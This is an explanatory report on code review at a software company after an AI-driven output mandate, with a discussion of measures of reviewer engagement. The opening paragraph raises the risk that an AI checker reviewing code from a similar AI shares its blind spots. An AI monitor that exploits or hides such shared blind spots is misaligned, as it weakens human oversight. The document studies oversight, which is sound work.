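Ghanem is mainly concerned with AI systems that check code written by similar AI systems. If both learned from the same examples, the checker may miss the mistakes the writer tends to make, even if it catches most faults planted by people. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis to test, although earlier studies have found that different language models tend to make the same errors.

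### Code review after a demand to double output

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this review at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

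Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a substantive human review, meaning at least one written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed near 50%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

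These percentages hide an increase in the amount of human review. The next table applies the changing shares to the growing total, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So reviewers seem to have kept engaging with code, but their comments covered a much smaller share of it.

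Reviewers probably read each line less carefully. By the figures in the table, each person reviewed about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the pull requests they reviewed were typical, each reviewer had nearly three times as many lines to read. He and colleagues did not measure reading time, but reviewers seem unlikely to have spent three times as long reading.

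The company kept up with the rise in volume by having more changes bypass human reviewers. Much of the checking moved to automated review, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. Changes that still got a substantive human review did not move any faster. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

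Skipping human review could be sensible triage if the skipped changes were the safest ones, such as one-line corrections to a help page, which may not need a person's attention. But He and colleagues do not show how risky the skipped changes were. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so the company doesn't seem to have sorted them by who or what wrote the code. It may have sorted them by risk in some other way.

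The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the lighter review was harmless, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it. If people read less of the code, they may take longer to discover its faults. Counting reversals also leaves out security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that works but is hard to maintain.

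The most likely explanation is that the company spread limited human attention over much more code and used automated review to cover the rest. The data don't show that individual reviewers became careless, and they can't show whether the company chose the right changes to skip. They also come from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so review may have changed differently elsewhere.

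### What the usual measures of engagement show

Managers who want to know whether reviewers are still paying attention usually look at one of four measures:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Whether somebody worked too fast to have read it | People can spend a long time looking in the wrong place |
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI | The right rate depends on how often the AI is wrong |
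| Comments | That somebody found something to say | Careful readers may have nothing to add |
| Planted faults caught | How many known faults reviewers find | Real faults may be different |

Review time is most useful for spotting extremes. Among the people who checked emissions figures, the fastest quarter were less accurate than the rest, but extra time made little difference among the others. The screeners who missed more knives took no less time than their colleagues. Software records usually measure how long a change was open, including the hours when nobody was looking at it. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or closure, but people did not necessarily spend 20% longer reading them.

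An override rate, like the acceptance rate for the advertisement flags, means little without an estimate of the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. If precision rises from 30% to 60%, a perfect reviewer's rejection rate falls from 70% to 40%, and a manager could mistake this for complacency. A manager could also mistake a rise in rejections for stricter review. At the software company, the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15% while human review became less thorough.

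Comments are better evidence that somebody has read at least part of an item, as long as the count leaves out automated ones, which made up about half of the comments in the company's records. It also matters whether managers count comments per reviewer or per change. At this company, comments per reviewer stayed flat while comments per change fell, and only the count per change showed how much code was getting through without discussion. Setting a target for comments would make them less informative, because reviewers could easily meet it with trivial remarks.

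Of the four, only planted faults directly test whether reviewers find problems. But they measure only missed faults. A screener could catch every planted threat by stopping every bag, so an airport also needs to know how many harmless bags each screener stops. In software, a planted fault could reach customers if the reviewer misses it, so the company needs a reliable way to remove it before release.

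A company can avoid some of these problems by choosing approved items at random and having a second person examine them closely, without seeing the first decision or the AI's advice. This finds real faults, including kinds nobody thought to plant. It works well for code, where faults are fairly common, but poorly for bombs, which are rare. Ruling out rare problems also takes a lot of work. If the second reviewer finds no serious faults in 100 silently approved changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean up to 30 serious faults a month at a company that silently approves 1,000 changes a month.
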